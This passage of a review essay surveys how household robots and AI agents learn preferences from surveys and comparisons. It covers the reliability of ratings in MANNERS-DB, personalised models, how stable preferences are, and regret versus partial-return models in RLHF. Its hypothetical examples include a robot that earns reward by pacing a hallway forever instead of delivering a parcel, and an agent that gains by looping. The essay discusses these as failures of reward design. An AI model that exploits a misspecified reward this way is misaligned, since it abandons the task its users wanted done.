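Both figures come from the same ratings. Suppose each rating is the sum of a value that the scene has for everyone and a personal deviation. Call the variance of the scene values $\sigma_s^2$ and the variance of the deviations $\sigma_e^2$. The agreement between two single respondents, called the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from the scenes:

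$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Averaging $k$ respondents leaves the scene values alone but divides the variance of the deviations by $k$, because high and low ratings partly cancel. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For vacuuming, the personal deviations vary about 2.2 times as much as the scenes do. Averaging over 12 respondents reduces that ratio to 0.18, which gives a reliability of 0.85. The researchers state 15 ratings per scene, which would give 0.87, but the published coefficients match 12. A high coefficient means that another group of 12 similar people would produce nearly the same averages, even if they disagreed with each other as much as the original 12 did.

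If respondents agree even slightly, the average of their ratings will be reliable with enough respondents. The correlation between two respondents' ratings of carrying drinks is only 0.05, but about 80 respondents per scene would bring the reliability of the average to 0.8.

| Action | Two single respondents | Average of all respondents | Ceiling for predicting one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mopping the floor | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
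| Vacuum cleaning | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Picking things up | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Starting a conversation | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Carrying warm food | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Carrying drinks | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

*Agreement in MANNERS-DB. Starting a conversation is along an arrow, the other actions inside a circle. The last column is the square root of the first.*

The last column matters most for a robot that serves one person. Even if a reward model predicted the true average for every scene exactly, its predictions could not correlate with a single person's ratings above $\sqrt{\rho}$. That limit is 0.33 for starting a conversation, the action closest to announcing a parcel.

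Low values in the first column can occur without strong disagreement. If everyone rated carrying drinks 4 in nearly every scene, the ratings would hardly differ between scenes, and small personal deviations would be enough to push the correlation towards zero. The researchers suggest that carrying food, drinks and small objects is less intrusive and that its appropriateness is more ambiguous. Distinguishing mild indifference from real conflict would require looking at the spread of the ratings.

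The researchers also report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, at 0.89 for the circle actions and 0.85 for the arrow actions. They compute one value for each set of eight actions, so it probably reflects whether people who rate one action highly also rate the others highly. If one respondent gave every action a 5 and another gave every action a 2, alpha would be high even though the two disagreed on every action.

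### Averages, individuals and groups

Most researchers average the ratings. When they know nothing about a new user, the average is a sensible guess because it minimises the expected squared error for someone drawn from the same population as the respondents. But an average of 3 can mean that everyone was lukewarm, or that half the respondents gave a 1 and half a 5. In the second case, a robot that relies on the average will be about two points off for everybody. Training can also make an agent almost always choose the option that only a narrow majority preferred, as the previous section showed.

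Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues model each respondent separately instead. Their system StARS, from July 2026, borrows a technique that shops and streaming services use for recommendations. People who have agreed on some scenes will probably agree on others, so the ratings of similar people help to fill in what one person did not rate. StARS predicts the rating that respondent $u$ would give action $a$ in scene $i$ as

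$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = \big(p_u \odot (q_i + h_i) + h_i\big)^{\top} r_a + b_u + b_i + b$$

Here $p_u$, $q_i$ and $r_a$ are lists of numbers that the system learns for the respondent, the scene and the action, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A neural network computes $h_i$ from a description of the scene. The remaining terms are offsets, including $b_u$, which reflects whether a respondent tends to give high or low ratings.

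Ozbey and colleagues tested StARS on MannersDB+, an extension of MANNERS-DB to three robots and nine actions. The dataset has 9,238 annotations from 444 people, who each rated about 21 scenes. (*GRACE* gives 9,238 as the number of people, apparently by mistake.) Models given only the scene had correlations of about 0.3 with individual ratings. The ceiling calculated above averages 0.36 over the 16 actions in MANNERS-DB, so a better description of the scene might not have helped much. Adding information about the respondent raised the best model's correlation from 0.31 to 0.57 and cut its typical error from 1.26 to 1.09 points.

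The gains were smaller on SocNav1, in which 12 people rated how suitable a robot's position was among people and objects. The best scene-only model already had a correlation of 0.92, and StARS raised it to 0.94. This may be because people disagree less about where a robot should be than about whether it should vacuum.

Some of the improvement on MannersDB+ may not help a robot choose what to do. The offset $b_u$ is the same for every action, so learning that someone gives low ratings makes the predictions more accurate without changing which action has the highest predicted rating. Ozbey and colleagues report prediction error and correlation, but neither measures how often StARS picks an action that the person would have rated highest.

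They also trained StARS on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, because a household will not rate 21 scenes before using the robot. The first few ratings from each person improved accuracy the most, and the gains levelled off towards the full dataset. These results cover only StARS, so they do not show how much better it is than a scene-only model when each person has given only two or three ratings.

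For someone who was never surveyed, StARS has no $p_u$ and no $b_u$. A developer could leave those terms out and predict from the scene and the action, much as averaging does. If the scene is also new, $q_i$ and $b_i$ are missing, and only the network's output for the scene description remains. The tests did not cover this case. Ozbey and colleagues held out individual annotations rather than people, so most respondents in the test data also appeared in the training data. They suggest that a deployed robot could start from the survey and adapt as its user corrects or interrupts it.

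Researchers can also look for groups of respondents, a middle option between one average and 444 profiles. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, assume that people broadly agree on what serves a value such as comfort or safety but differ in how much weight they give each value. In the parcel example, the two values could be quiet and being informed. Everyone agrees that waiting serves quiet and speaking serves being informed. One group gives quiet a weight of 0.8 and being informed 0.2, so it wants the robot to wait. Another gives quiet 0.3 and being informed 0.7, so it wants the robot to speak. The two dissenters in the survey of ten would then belong to a group with its own policy.

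The algorithm learns this from people's answers about which option serves a given value better and which option they prefer overall. It fits both kinds of answer with the Bradley-Terry model, assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, adjusts the weights, and repeats. More groups describe individuals better, but some groups may then barely differ, so the algorithm balances accuracy against how much the groups differ. The 2025 version used real data on choices between train routes, where each choice is separate from the others.

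In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the method to sequences of actions and trained a policy for each group. They used two simulated worlds, a firefighting world that sets professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and a car world that sets reaching the destination against safety and comfort. The respondents were also simulated, with 15 programs using five different sets of weights in the firefighting world and 28 programs using 14 sets in the car world.

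The algorithm found four or five groups among the firefighters, and the groups' weights predicted 96.8% of the programs' held-out comparisons. In the car world, it found only four to six groups for the 14 sets of weights and predicted 90.8% of the comparisons. A version that learned only from comparisons collected in advance predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' comparisons, but the policies trained on its reward were incompetent. The full method avoided this by collecting new comparisons of the agent's own behaviour as it learned. Both sets of results come from programs built to fit the assumption that people share values but weight them differently, so they can't show that real households divide into such groups or that people agree on what counts as quiet.

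A new person would have to answer some questions before the algorithm could place them in a group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that their method needs more data for this than methods that learn a numerical profile of each user. Their method's advantage is that people can read the weights. Someone who has never compared two robot actions might still know that they would rather hear about parcels than have quiet, and could pick a policy on that basis.

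### Who answered, and about which situations

The MANNERS-DB paper describes its respondents as a varied group of English speakers. The companion-robot respondents answered in Chinese, and Xu and colleagues note that their margins of error don't account for how the results might change with new participants. The two surveys differ in format, robot and list of actions, so comparing them can't show whether English and Chinese speakers have different standards for robots.

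The designers' choice of situations is at least as limiting. MANNERS-DB contains one living room, which the researchers chose because they thought it more complex than a bedroom or a bathroom. In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) point out that a crowd in a living room may be a party, where the robot can serve food or start talking, while the same crowd in an office may be a meeting. They added ratings for five office spaces, including a hallway and a meeting room, and built a network that processes the room and the people separately. As the network learns each new space, it also retrains on stored examples from earlier ones. It outperformed several existing methods, but it needs human ratings from every new space, so it doesn't directly help in a space nobody has rated, such as a kitchen.

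Each picture also shows a single instant, so a respondent can't tell whether the robot has just vacuumed or whether someone sent it away a minute ago. Xu and colleagues include such history in some scenarios, but their respondents judge only the general behaviour. The same mark for "comfort" could cover a quiet sentence or a long speech.

The description that a network receives can omit things that respondents saw. The 29 numbers for a MANNERS-DB scene record how far away the three nearest people are and whether they face the robot, but not whether there is a telephone, what time of day it is, or whether the people in the room know each other. The network therefore can't learn how any of these omitted details affects the ratings.

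## Do survey answers show what people want once the agent acts?

Suppose a survey respondent reads about the parcel and the work call and answers that the robot should wait. A year later she owns such a robot. It waits while she is on a call, a courier who needs a signature drives off, and she is annoyed. She may have been unsure of her survey answer and could as easily have chosen "speak". She may have changed her mind since. Or her survey answer and her annoyance may measure different things, because the researchers asked her about a robot in someone else's doorway and she is now reacting to a missed delivery.

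The remedy depends on which of these happened. Random errors mostly cancel out if researchers collect more answers, and researchers can ask again if people change their minds. But if researchers asked the wrong question, more answers will make their estimate more precise without bringing it closer to what people want.

To tell the causes apart, researchers have to question the same person at least twice. Suppose each rating is the sum of the person's view, $w$, and an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared difference between two ratings is then

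$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1 - y_2)^2\big] = (w_1 - w_2)^2 + 2\sigma^2$$

People's views probably don't change within a few minutes, so if researchers repeat a question that soon, the difference between a person's two ratings measures the noise. Suppose the squared difference averages 0.5 on a five-point scale, which corresponds to a typical error of half a point in each rating. If the average is 1.5 when they repeat the question a year later, people's views have typically moved by about a point. If it is 1.5 when they ask a different question in the same sitting, the extra difference comes from the question. Few studies make all of these comparisons, and several change the question and the date at once.

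### Noise and changes of mind

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two fictional patients, and participants chose which one should get the only available kidney. The study involved no robot or other agent, but reward models are often trained on pairwise choices like these.

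In the larger of the two studies, 82 people started and 52 answered enough questions for the analysis. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients swapped and their features reordered to make the pairs hard to recognise. On pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, individuals gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any pair.

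These figures slightly overstate how consistent people are. A person's usual answer is the one they give at least half the time, so someone who answered all 20 repetitions by tossing a coin would still appear about 59% consistent.

The inconsistency doesn't seem to come from carelessness. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual one. For one pair, for instance, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. Participants were least consistent when a Bradley-Terry model of their own answers gave the two patients similar scores. This is partly because the model is fitted to the same inconsistent answers, but it also fits the idea that people waver over close choices.

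Noise like this does limited damage. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 95% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and found that the same person's models made different predictions. They take this as a sign that people may change how they decide, but models fitted to about 60 noisy answers each would differ somewhat even if the person's views never changed.

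Partovi and Zukerman (2019), in *Influence of Time and Risk on Response Acceptability*, waited much longer between questions. Their participants read speech recognition software's four best guesses at each spoken request to a household robot, then decided how they would respond. They could fetch the object, ask whether they had the right one, ask the speaker to choose between several, or ask the speaker to rephrase the request. They answered for both a low-risk case, where the object stays in the room, and a high-risk case, where it goes to a remote location. A year and a half to two years later, 34 of the original 40 people rated several responses to the same requests from 1 to 5. The researchers didn't tell participants that they had seen the requests before.

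In 133 of 292 low-risk cases and 169 of 292 high-risk cases, participants in Partovi and Zukerman's study rated the type of response they had originally chosen below the highest rating they used anywhere in the second round. Partovi and Zukerman describe this as participants marking down their earlier choices, but participants gave no ratings in the first round. The researchers assigned each original choice the participant's highest second-round rating, so its score could only stay the same or fall.

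Another comparison avoids this problem. The two researchers had trained a classifier to imitate the choices of one of them, and in 107 low-risk cases it picked a different type of response than the participant had picked two years earlier. Participants rated the classifier's response higher in 47 of these cases and their own earlier choice higher in 32. In the 126 high-risk cases, they rated the classifier's response higher in 46 and their own higher in 55. Neither difference was statistically significant, so when the two disagreed, participants' earlier choices predicted their ratings no better than the classifier's choices did.

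In the low-risk cases, people first chose immediate action 61% of the time and confirmation only 9% of the time, yet they later rated confirmation higher. The study can't establish whether they had changed their minds, because nobody repeated the questions after a few minutes to measure the noise in the answers, and the task differed between rounds. In the first round, people put themselves in the robot's place and picked from four general types of response. In the second, they judged finished responses, some of which included pictures of the objects.

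One participant said the robot should ask for a rephrasing when the transcripts included both "get the paint on the wall" and "get the painting on the wall". The same person later rated that response 1 but gave a 5 to a robot that showed a picture and asked whether this was the right object. Confirming with a picture may be less tedious than it sounds in a list of options.

Partovi and Zukerman suggest that several reasonable responses may be equally acceptable. That would fit the companion-robot survey by Xu and colleagues, whose respondents agreed more about which behaviours were acceptable than about which was best. If so, people can switch between acceptable options without changing their standards, and a robot that follows an old answer will often still act acceptably.

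### General priorities and particular cases

Economists distinguish between what people say they want, their stated preference, and what their choices show, their revealed preference. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the two for language models, using survey data from late 2023. In the survey, 1,396 people first said how important various qualities of an AI reply were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative, and then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100.

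Reply length, which the survey had not mentioned, was more strongly associated with the ratings than any other feature the researchers measured. Among replies to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They first measured each of seven qualities by a feature of the text, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for factual content. When a quality was one standard deviation higher in someone's priorities, the weight of the matching text feature in that person's ratings rose by 0.08 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they instead measured the qualities by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the reply, the weight rose by 0.93 points.

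Capital letters are a poor measure of how factual a reply is, and participants' own impressions of factual content hardly depended on them, so the first result is weak evidence that people don't know what they want. The second measure is closer to what people meant when they said they cared about facts. But it is also an average over many raters, so some of the improvement may come from reduced noise. An effect of 0.93 points is also small, given that the best and worst replies to a prompt typically differed by 52 points.

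Participants' written requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how much weight they gave length in their ratings, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

Neither stated priorities nor specific requests helped much in predicting which reply an individual would prefer. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put 65.8% of new pairs in the right order. Adding stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding specific requests brought 0.13 percentage points. Noise was again part of the reason. Participants had a median of six conversations each, and the weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations were almost unrelated to those from the other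 half. Chen and colleagues found statistical evidence that people differ in lasting ways, most of all in how much they value length, but six conversations are too few to measure one person's weights.

People may also know what they want but fail to put it into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then chose from 13 new pairs. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices and another copy the person's written instructions. The copy with the earlier choices predicted the new choices correctly 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions did so 71% of the time.

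With no information about the person, the model was right 65% of the time. The instructions added six percentage points and the choices added nine. Two earlier choices helped as much as the instructions if they came from the harder problems or from those designed to expose inconsistent attitudes to risk.

People's instructions seem to have done worse because of what they left out. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, they were about six times as long, and an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Where the agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

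This test somewhat favours the agent given people's choices, because Ellis and Huang scored both agents by how well they predicted more choices of the same kind. Any habit or recurring mistake in the first 13 choices would help predict the next 13. They also didn't measure how often people would repeat their own choices, so some of the remaining 26% may be noise that no method could predict. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the same choices, did about as well as Claude, at 75%.

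For the household robot, the result supports using survey cases rather than general questions. Respondents who rank speaking and waiting during a work call are choosing between particular actions, much like choosing between two lotteries, whereas writing "be polite and don't disturb me" means giving the kind of instruction that people find hard to complete. The comparison is loose, though, because Ellis and Huang's participants could win real money, while survey respondents don't have to live with the robot.

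### Imagined and real consequences

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people act as they say they would. They adapted the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one. Students came into a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. In fact, the machine gave no shocks.

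Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% let the five mice be shocked rather than redirect the shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation, and 34% of them said they would let the five be shocked. A model trained on the written answers would therefore have learned that people refuse to redirect the shock about twice as often as they actually do.

The laboratory choice was not completely real either. Students said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55% sure that no shocks would come, although leaving out the most sceptical ones did not change the results. The two groups were also made up of different people, so the experiment shows that their averages differed but not how many individuals would act against their own answer.

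All the students had earlier judged ten other imaginary dilemmas. Those judgements predicted the answers of the group that read about imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what the laboratory group did with live mice. Critics pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show a significant difference between the groups. Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded this in their reply and said that the experiment had been too small to settle the point. The laboratory group also made its choice one to two weeks after judging the dilemmas, while the other group read about the mice after finishing them, apparently in the same sitting. Some of the apparent failure of prediction could therefore be ordinary change over that time.

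Bostyn and colleagues suggest that the gap between the groups may arise because people with no experience of such a situation misjudge it, or because they answer hypothetical questions in a way that makes them look good. Inexperience seems the more likely problem with household robots, since few respondents have had one interrupt them.

Small changes to an imaginary case can also change people's judgements. In the standard trolley problem, these judgements depend on the role of the person who has to act. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) moved the problem to a more familiar setting, and the difference between the roles reversed.

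Respondents who judge an action before its consequences are known also have to guess how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much that guess can matter in an experiment with 200 people and two shopping chatbots. They gave each person a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products with hidden features. Participants questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated its service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

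The researchers had trained one chatbot on judgements made at the end of a conversation, and the other on judgements made after a simulation of what happened next. A language model supplied both sets of judgements, so only the ratings in this final experiment came from people.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
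| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

*People's ratings of two shopping chatbots, from 1 to 5, and how often they regretted their decision.*

The chatbots' first ratings were equal, but their second ratings differed by more than a point, because the first chatbot often led people to buy products that did not meet their requirement. The participants still wanted 8K resolution, but when they gave their first ratings they did not know whether the product had it. Asking them again before they found out would probably have produced much the same rating. The woman who ticked "wait" may also have lacked a fact, if she assumed that the parcel would still be there after the call.

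The experiment was simpler than most real situations because participants had been told what to want, and a product either met the requirement or did not. At home, a good decision can turn out badly. If the robot waits because couriers usually leave parcels at the door, and this one doesn't, its owner may give it a 1 even though waiting was sensible. Judgements made in hindsight therefore measure luck as well as conduct, and researchers need many of them to average out the luck.

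### When the survey is the better guide

Choices and reactions are also imperfect evidence of what people want, and survey answers are not necessarily worse. People act from habit, make mistakes and give in to temptation. Someone might tell her robot on Sunday to keep her work phone out of reach during dinner, then order it to hand over the phone at dinner on Monday. A robot that learned only from Monday's order would infer that she wants the phone. Ellis and Huang note that stated and revealed preferences can diverge because people give too much weight to the present or want to make a good impression, and that it may then be unclear what a person truly prefers.

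*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found that people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical version of it, according to Bostyn and colleagues' summary. The mouse experiment, by contrast, might suggest that people behave better than they say they would, at least by the standard of minimising harm. Few participants in the money study would want a machine to copy what they did. Their hypothetical answers are arguably the better training data, because they record the standard that people think they should meet.

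Ratings of real replies can also contain mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer replies as more factual and informative. If some of those replies were longer but no more factual or informative, raters gave them extra points they didn't deserve, and might take those points back after checking the facts.

This defence of surveys is especially strong when researchers ask about appropriateness, because people often don't feel like doing what is appropriate. In the family from the first section, everyone interrupts the au pair's calls but not the father's. If asked whether a robot should treat the two differently, some of them might sincerely say no. Their answers would not predict their own behaviour, but a developer could still have good reason to train the robot on those answers.

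But the defence holds only if respondents have thought about the question. Boerstler and colleagues' participants took an average of 8.5 seconds to answer each repeated question about who should get a kidney, and half of those answers took six seconds or less. People are unlikely to give more thought to a survey about parcels. Researchers who want considered views would have to give people time and reasons to think, for instance by describing what might happen after each action and letting them revise their answers.

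They could also ask people again afterwards. If the woman who demanded her phone on Monday is glad on Tuesday that she had it, her Sunday instruction was probably too strict. If she wishes the robot had refused, Monday's demand was probably a lapse. Her Tuesday view could be mistaken too, but by then she knows what she asked for on both days and what happened.

Until someone asks the woman what she wants, an agent with conflicting evidence has to choose which evidence to follow. Ellis and Huang also gave agents both a person's instructions and their earlier choices, and looked at the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, and GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, in 49%. The researchers suspect the difference comes from how the two companies train their models, but they didn't test this. If household robots behave similarly,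 whether the woman gets her phone may depend on which company's model her robot uses.

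## How can the agent learn something other than what respondents meant?

A robot trained on the parcel survey can go wrong even in the situations the ten respondents judged, and even if they meant their answers and would give the same ones next year. The answers alone don't show why eight of them preferred waiting. They may have liked the idea of a quiet minute, or they may have thought that the call would soon end and the robot could speak then. If researchers assume respondents wanted the quiet itself, they give the robot a reason to stay silent for as long as it can, but if they assume respondents were thinking ahead, they give it a reason to speak when the call ends.

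### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap between two scores into a probability of choice, but researchers must decide what the scores measure. When respondents compare clips of behaviour, most researchers follow Christiano and colleagues in scoring each clip by the sum of its rewards, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best available.

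Let $V^*(s)$ be the largest total reward the agent can expect from situation $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the largest total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. The regret of an action is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$. It is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its actions. The two models give these probabilities that a respondent prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

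$$P_{\text{return}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{clip 1}} r - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} r\Big) \qquad P_{\text{regret}} = \sigma\big(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1\big)$$

Suppose the household robot is carrying the parcel to its owner and gets a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives. In one clip it takes two steps towards her, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that respondents will split evenly. But the robot that walked away will arrive four steps later than it could have, so its clip has a regret of 4, while the other has a regret of 0. The regret model predicts that 98% of respondents will prefer the robot that approaches. Knox and colleagues give an example with the same numbers and suspect that their readers will agree with the regret model.

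Now suppose researchers don't know the reward, and eight of ten respondents prefer the approaching robot. A researcher who assumes that preferences depend on regret, and that every step carries the same penalty, sets four times that penalty equal to ln 4 and gets a penalty of 0.35 per step. A researcher who assumes that preferences depend on partial return concludes that a step towards the owner earns 0.69 more than a step away. Rewards of −0.10 for a step towards the owner and −0.79 for a step away fit that difference, and a robot trained on them delivers the parcel. Rewards of +1.00 and +0.31 fit it equally well, but a robot trained on them earns 1.31 every time it steps forward and back, so it does best by pacing the hallway forever and never delivering the parcel.

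More answers of the same kind would not help the second researcher, because this is again the problem of undetermined constants. Knox and colleagues prove that the problem also affects comparisons of equally long clips whenever the length of a task can vary.

They also describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. Someone who always prefers the clip with the higher return will rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Researchers therefore can't work out whether the agent should gamble, even from an unlimited number of such answers. If people's answers sometimes varied, researchers could infer the size of the win from how often they did, so perfectly consistent respondents are less informative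 here. By contrast, Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited answers covering every pair of clips determine the best policies.

The two models also rank clips differently when a clip ends just before something bad happens. In another of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has lost nothing so far. A clip that stops just before the robot interrupts a phone call would have a higher partial return for the same reason.

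Knox and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, compare clips of a simulated delivery vehicle. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better and led to better policies. It assumes that respondents can recognise the best action, which is easier on a small map than in a stranger's home. It also assumes that they ignore luck, and so would mark down a robot for buying a lottery ticket even if it won.

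### Using the wrong model without much harm

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that training based on partial return works as well as it does. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) suggest that the numbers researchers treat as rewards are then actually the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each action's regret. The best action in every situation scores zero and all others score less, so an agent that maximises the total still picks the best action every time.

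This would also solve the earlier problem of unknown constants in the phone call example. During the call, waiting scores 0 and speaking scores −1.39. After the call, the scores are reversed. The robot just takes the action with the higher score in its current situation, so nobody needs to compare situations.

But researchers only have estimates, and the best action may come out at 0.1 or −0.1 instead of zero. An agent that treats these estimates as rewards can then gain by going round in circles, or lose so much by continuing that it rushes to finish. Knox and colleagues looked for this in 1,080 training runs on small simulated grids, with answers generated by a program. In 75 runs, treating the estimates as rewards led to a different level of performance than taking the highest-scoring action. The researchers predicted which approach would do better based on whether the most rewarding loop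 had a positive or negative total and whether the best policy finished the task. They were right in 73 of those 75 runs.

More data helps with this error if it is the right kind. When researchers added clips that continued after the task was over, in which the agent stood still and received no reward, the best actions' scores moved closer to zero, and larger training sets brought them closer still.

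The choice between the two interpretations of people's judgements makes no practical difference for a language model that gives a single reply. Knox and colleagues point out that the same training code finds the highest-scoring replies under either one. The interpretation matters when a conversation has several turns. If people judged each reply by regret, they already took into account where it would lead, so the model can choose the best reply at each turn. A model trained to do this may neglect the rest of the conversation if people judged only the reply in front of them.

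### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), taught participants the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, so that everyone's reward was known. A vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of routes. Some groups saw each route's partial return or regret on the screen, some learned to calculate it themselves, and some answered a reworded question.

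| Change | People per group | Answers moved towards partial return | Answers moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

*Whether each change brought people's answers significantly closer to the model it was meant to promote, compared with a control group.*

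The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" To promote partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to promote regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making. The regret version may have had little effect because people in the control group already based their answers largely on regret. The researchers suspect that working out regret and then learning a new game tired people out.

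Answers that fit the model better usually produced better rewards. But people who had learned to judge by partial return followed that model closely, and the rewards fitted to their answers still did worse than those from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this happened because partial-return answers can't determine the reward. So people's answers have to contain the information the agent needs, as well as fit the model the algorithm assumes.

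The researchers also tried rewording in a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. They asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping the respondents would take luck into account. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. With groups this small, the effect of any one wording is uncertain, but researchers evidently can't rely on their intuition about how people will read a question.

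In a survey about manners, researchers can't show respondents the correct regret, because they don't yet know the reward, which the survey is meant to find. But they can ask about the robot's decision ("Did the robot act appropriately?") instead of the outcome ("Did the visit go well?"). Respondents would probably answer the question about the decision more in line with the regret model, though none of these experiments tested questions about appropriateness.

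### What respondents think the robot can do

The regret model also assumes that respondents expect the agent to act perfectly from then on. They may expect much less of it, or credit it with abilities it doesn't have. A respondent might choose "wait" because she assumes the robot will notice when the call ends. If it can't, it may keep waiting in the doorway long afterwards, and interrupting the call briefly would have been better.

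*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the best possible policy in the regret formula with the policy that the respondent imagines the agent will follow. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if respondents choose it because they overestimate how well the car drives, the trained car may drive off the cliff.

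The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect people's judgements by showing participants pairs of videos from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After quality checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crashes will have the stronger preference for caution about 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the safe car. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

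The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so its results may not apply to hesitant respondents. The crashes may also have made people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they thought of this car. Participants' written comments suggest a lower opinion of the car's skills, but the researchers asked for those comments right after the video.

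Dandekar and colleagues also calculate how much a wrong belief can cost. Suppose respondents misjudge the value of one action in one situation by $\delta$, compared with the belief that would have led to the best trained policy. The expected total reward of the trained agent then satisfies

$$J_{\text{trained}} \ge J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the worst case, the agent repeats the mistake at every step and loses $\delta$ each time. If each later step counts for nine tenths of the one before, those losses add up to at most $10\delta$. Misjudging the value of waiting by 0.5 could therefore cost up to 5. If respondents misjudge several actions, the largest error takes the place of $\delta$.

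The proof applies when respondents compare single actions and answer without noise, and the agent stores a separate choice for each situation and obeys every answer. It doesn't cover neural networks, where a mistaken answer about one situation can change the agent's behaviour in others.

In a simulation on a small grid with a cliff, underestimating a capable agent lowered its average return more than overestimating an error-prone one. The researchers made the agent move at random a fixed share of the time, and a program answered in place of respondents, using a correct or incorrect assumption about that share. When the agent made no random moves, the average return was 7.92 if the program assumed this correctly and 1.71 if it assumed 30% random moves. When 30% of moves were random, the correct assumption led to an average return of −3.70, only slightly better than the −4.07 from assuming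 there were none. With 10% random moves, assuming there were none led to a higher return than the correct assumption.

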